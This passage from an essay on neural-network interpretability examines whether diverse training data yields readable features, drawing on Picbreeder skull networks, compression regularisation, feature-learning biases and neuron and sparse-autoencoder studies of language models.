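This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. A million photographs may already be "diverse enough", in which case adding more should have little effect, just as the CoinRun ratings stopped rising after about 30,000 training levels. The networks trained on the larger collection also learned to match pictures with captions instead of predicting fixed categories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

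The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable the units are, because the test used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers repeated it for two networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but they understood much less about its ordinary behaviour. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern in language models. The most interpretable features were easy to recognise at all activation strengths, but the others became much harder to recognise as activations weakened.

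One result suggests that the level of abstraction matters. In both networks trained on 400 million pictures, later layers were clearly more interpretable than early ones. The difference was much smaller in networks of the same designs trained on 1 million photographs. If the larger collection mainly added new kinds of objects and scenes, the diversity hypothesis would predict better features in later layers. But the researchers think the features in early layers may also have become worse, which the hypothesis would not predict.

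### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can produce the same output and still be very different inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and the program made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Over many generations, one line of pictures led to a picture of a skull.

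Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical. Each network's only input is a position in the image, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activations as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular, and left-right symmetry appeared only at the output.

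They call the second kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several disconnected mechanisms do the work of one, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. A simplified skull shows what fracture means. Let $h$ be the brightness of the right eye at a distance from the middle of the picture. A network can draw both eyes with one weight:

$$b(x) = w\,h(|x|)$$

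Or it can draw each eye separately:

$$b(x) = \begin{cases} w_L\,h(-x) & \text{if } x < 0 \\ w_R\,h(x) & \text{if } x \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

If $w_L = w_R = w$, the pictures are identical. But changing $w$ brightens both eyes, while changing $w_L$ brightens only one.

Kumar and colleagues ran this test on the real networks by changing one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while every change they made to the trained network only distorted the picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can match on every observation and still differ under intervention. For the same reason, deleting the buzzsaw direction in CoinRun revealed more than looking at patches of the screen.

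Kumar and colleagues found disordered features in a network that gives the right colour for every pixel it learned to draw, so good performance doesn't guarantee readable features. But the network's training was narrow. It included only one skull, so the network had no need to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. The diversity hypothesis would therefore predict the disorder.

As a better test, they suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and many more. At some point the network might learn a general rule for skulls, or it might just add more separate mechanisms. The number of skulls would play the same role as the number of levels in CoinRun.

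The bred network is a possible counterexample to the "only if" part of the hypothesis, because it has readable features but draws only one skull. However, its ancestors drew other pictures, and symmetry appeared long before the skull did. People also chose which pictures to breed, so they may have favoured networks whose parts make sense to them. Kumar and colleagues think this open-ended search may matter more than the breeding algorithm. In an earlier experiment, the same algorithm produced networks that were more bloated when given a fixed target to reproduce.

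The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues tried other axes, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They found similar differences for two other Picbreeder pictures. All these networks are tiny, though, and the evidence for fracture in language models is less direct. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese.

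GPT-4 gets the addition right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned a single way of adding or may just have enough separate methods to cover every case. If they are right, wrong answers suggest that a model's methods are fractured in this way, but correct answers don't rule it out, so researchers have to look inside the model.

### More regular features from the same data

Kumar and colleagues doubted that ordinary gradient descent would find orderly features by itself. In a follow-up by a team that includes two of them, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but added a second network that tries to compress the first one's activations. The first network then minimizes

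$$\text{task error} + \lambda \times \text{compression error}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this favours them. The second network learns mainly from the activations it already compresses well, so that it doesn't simply adapt to the messy ones.

With this addition, networks trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetrical features, although their training data still contained only one butterfly. The improvement depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

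Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. They measured how long the networks took to get at least 99% of the other half right. The table gives the fastest of their four versions:

| Training | Median steps needed | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and compression | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
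| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Compression only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

Another version, used without weight decay, succeeded in only one of eight runs, and the researchers chose the settings by trial and error. Faster generalization doesn't necessarily mean more interpretable features. Still, the butterfly networks show that features can become more regular without more varied data.

### Features that matter but barely show

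A network can learn a feature perfectly but still represent it so weakly that researchers miss it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had to report the value of one entry, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is harder. The networks learned to do both perfectly on lists they hadn't seen in training.

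The easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the two directions with the most variation, the lists formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard one had almost no visible effect. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the lists also accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

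PCA would therefore pick the easy feature first, even if both features affected the output equally. Attribution is less prone to this bias, as the scenery and buzzsaw channels illustrated, so it partly protected Hilton's team.

Broad data may make the problem worse, since it contains many rare and complicated things that a network learns late. Researchers who look only at the strongest features could then conclude that the network is simpler than it is. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that some combinations of network, task and training method weakened or even reversed the bias toward simple features learned early.

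### Computation without nameable features

Diverse training can only produce interpretable features if the network's computation consists of things people can name. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether it does. The paper treats two common assumptions as logically independent: that networks represent features as directions, and that each feature has a meaning a person can understand.

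The essay gives the example of a counter in a computer program, which tracks how many times a step has run. The counter has an exact job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like this, researchers probably couldn't tell what it does by looking at the inputs that activate it. They would have to understand the surrounding computation first.

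Some knowledge may not correspond to a feature. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A network could move a knight correctly in chess using many small habits, without representing the rule anywhere. Similarly, if AlphaZero prefers one move because of a long search through possible continuations, the reason may not be contained in any activation.

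Kumar and colleagues discuss one possible example, a network that other researchers trained on a huge collection of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to keep track of the board, but apparently through a large number of narrow rules. One applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already pieces on B4 and C4. Each rule is easy to state, but together they are much harder to understand than the rules of Othello. The modular addition network, by contrast, has a short algorithm but individual units that are hard to name.

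The Othello network's behaviour could therefore be hard to explain even if the diversity hypothesis is true of every feature in it. These examples show that a network can work this way, but they don't show how much of a typical network's computation does.

### Have language models become easier to interpret?

Large language models learn from very broad data, so if the hypothesis is right, their features should be interpretable. Whether these models have become easier to interpret depends on whether one looks at individual neurons, directions in activation space or the whole model.

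Single neurons give a mixed picture. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran two models on the same text and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. In models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons followed

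$$R = cN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60%. The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as features competing for neurons. The most useful features get their own neurons, and a growing number of less useful ones have to share. Larger models would then have more readable neurons but even more unreadable ones. However, the study compares models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how broader training data would affect a model of fixed size.

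Researchers have had more success with directions. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), work on several families of language models suggests that interpretable directions are a general property of such models. Larger autoencoders also find more features and finer distinctions. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that this research does not examine how a model's own interpretability changes with more training. A better autoencoder may find more features even if the model itself has not become more interpretable.

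Sheppard and colleagues see signs of both orderly and fractured representations in language models. The models represent counting, colours and the days of the week in regular geometric patterns. But they also cite a study in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models represent well-covered topics in an orderly way and sparsely covered ones in a fractured way.

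That is close to the diversity hypothesis, applied to one topic at a time, but it doesn't separate the amount of data from its variety. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures how much interfering with a model's knowledge of a fact in one task affects other tasks, which could help to test the hypothesis. If a model uses the same representation of a fact in every task, the effects should carry over. Researchers could use this method to compare facts that appear equally often in training but in more or less varied contexts.

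Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a way of turning a model's activations into text, still describes activations as hard to understand. It adds that the output of earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, is also complex. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that any explanation of a terabyte-sized model may be too long for a person to grasp. This could be true even if every feature were interpretable, because nobody could take in a list of millions of features.

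Nick Cammarata, who developed the method for blinding the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, is more optimistic. Sheppard and colleagues cite his 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean* as suggesting that networks are easier to understand than people thought. They reply that researchers also need to judge whether a network's representations are good. Otherwise, when a feature makes no sense, researchers can't tell whether the network has learned something unfamiliar but useful or just a jumble of shortcuts.
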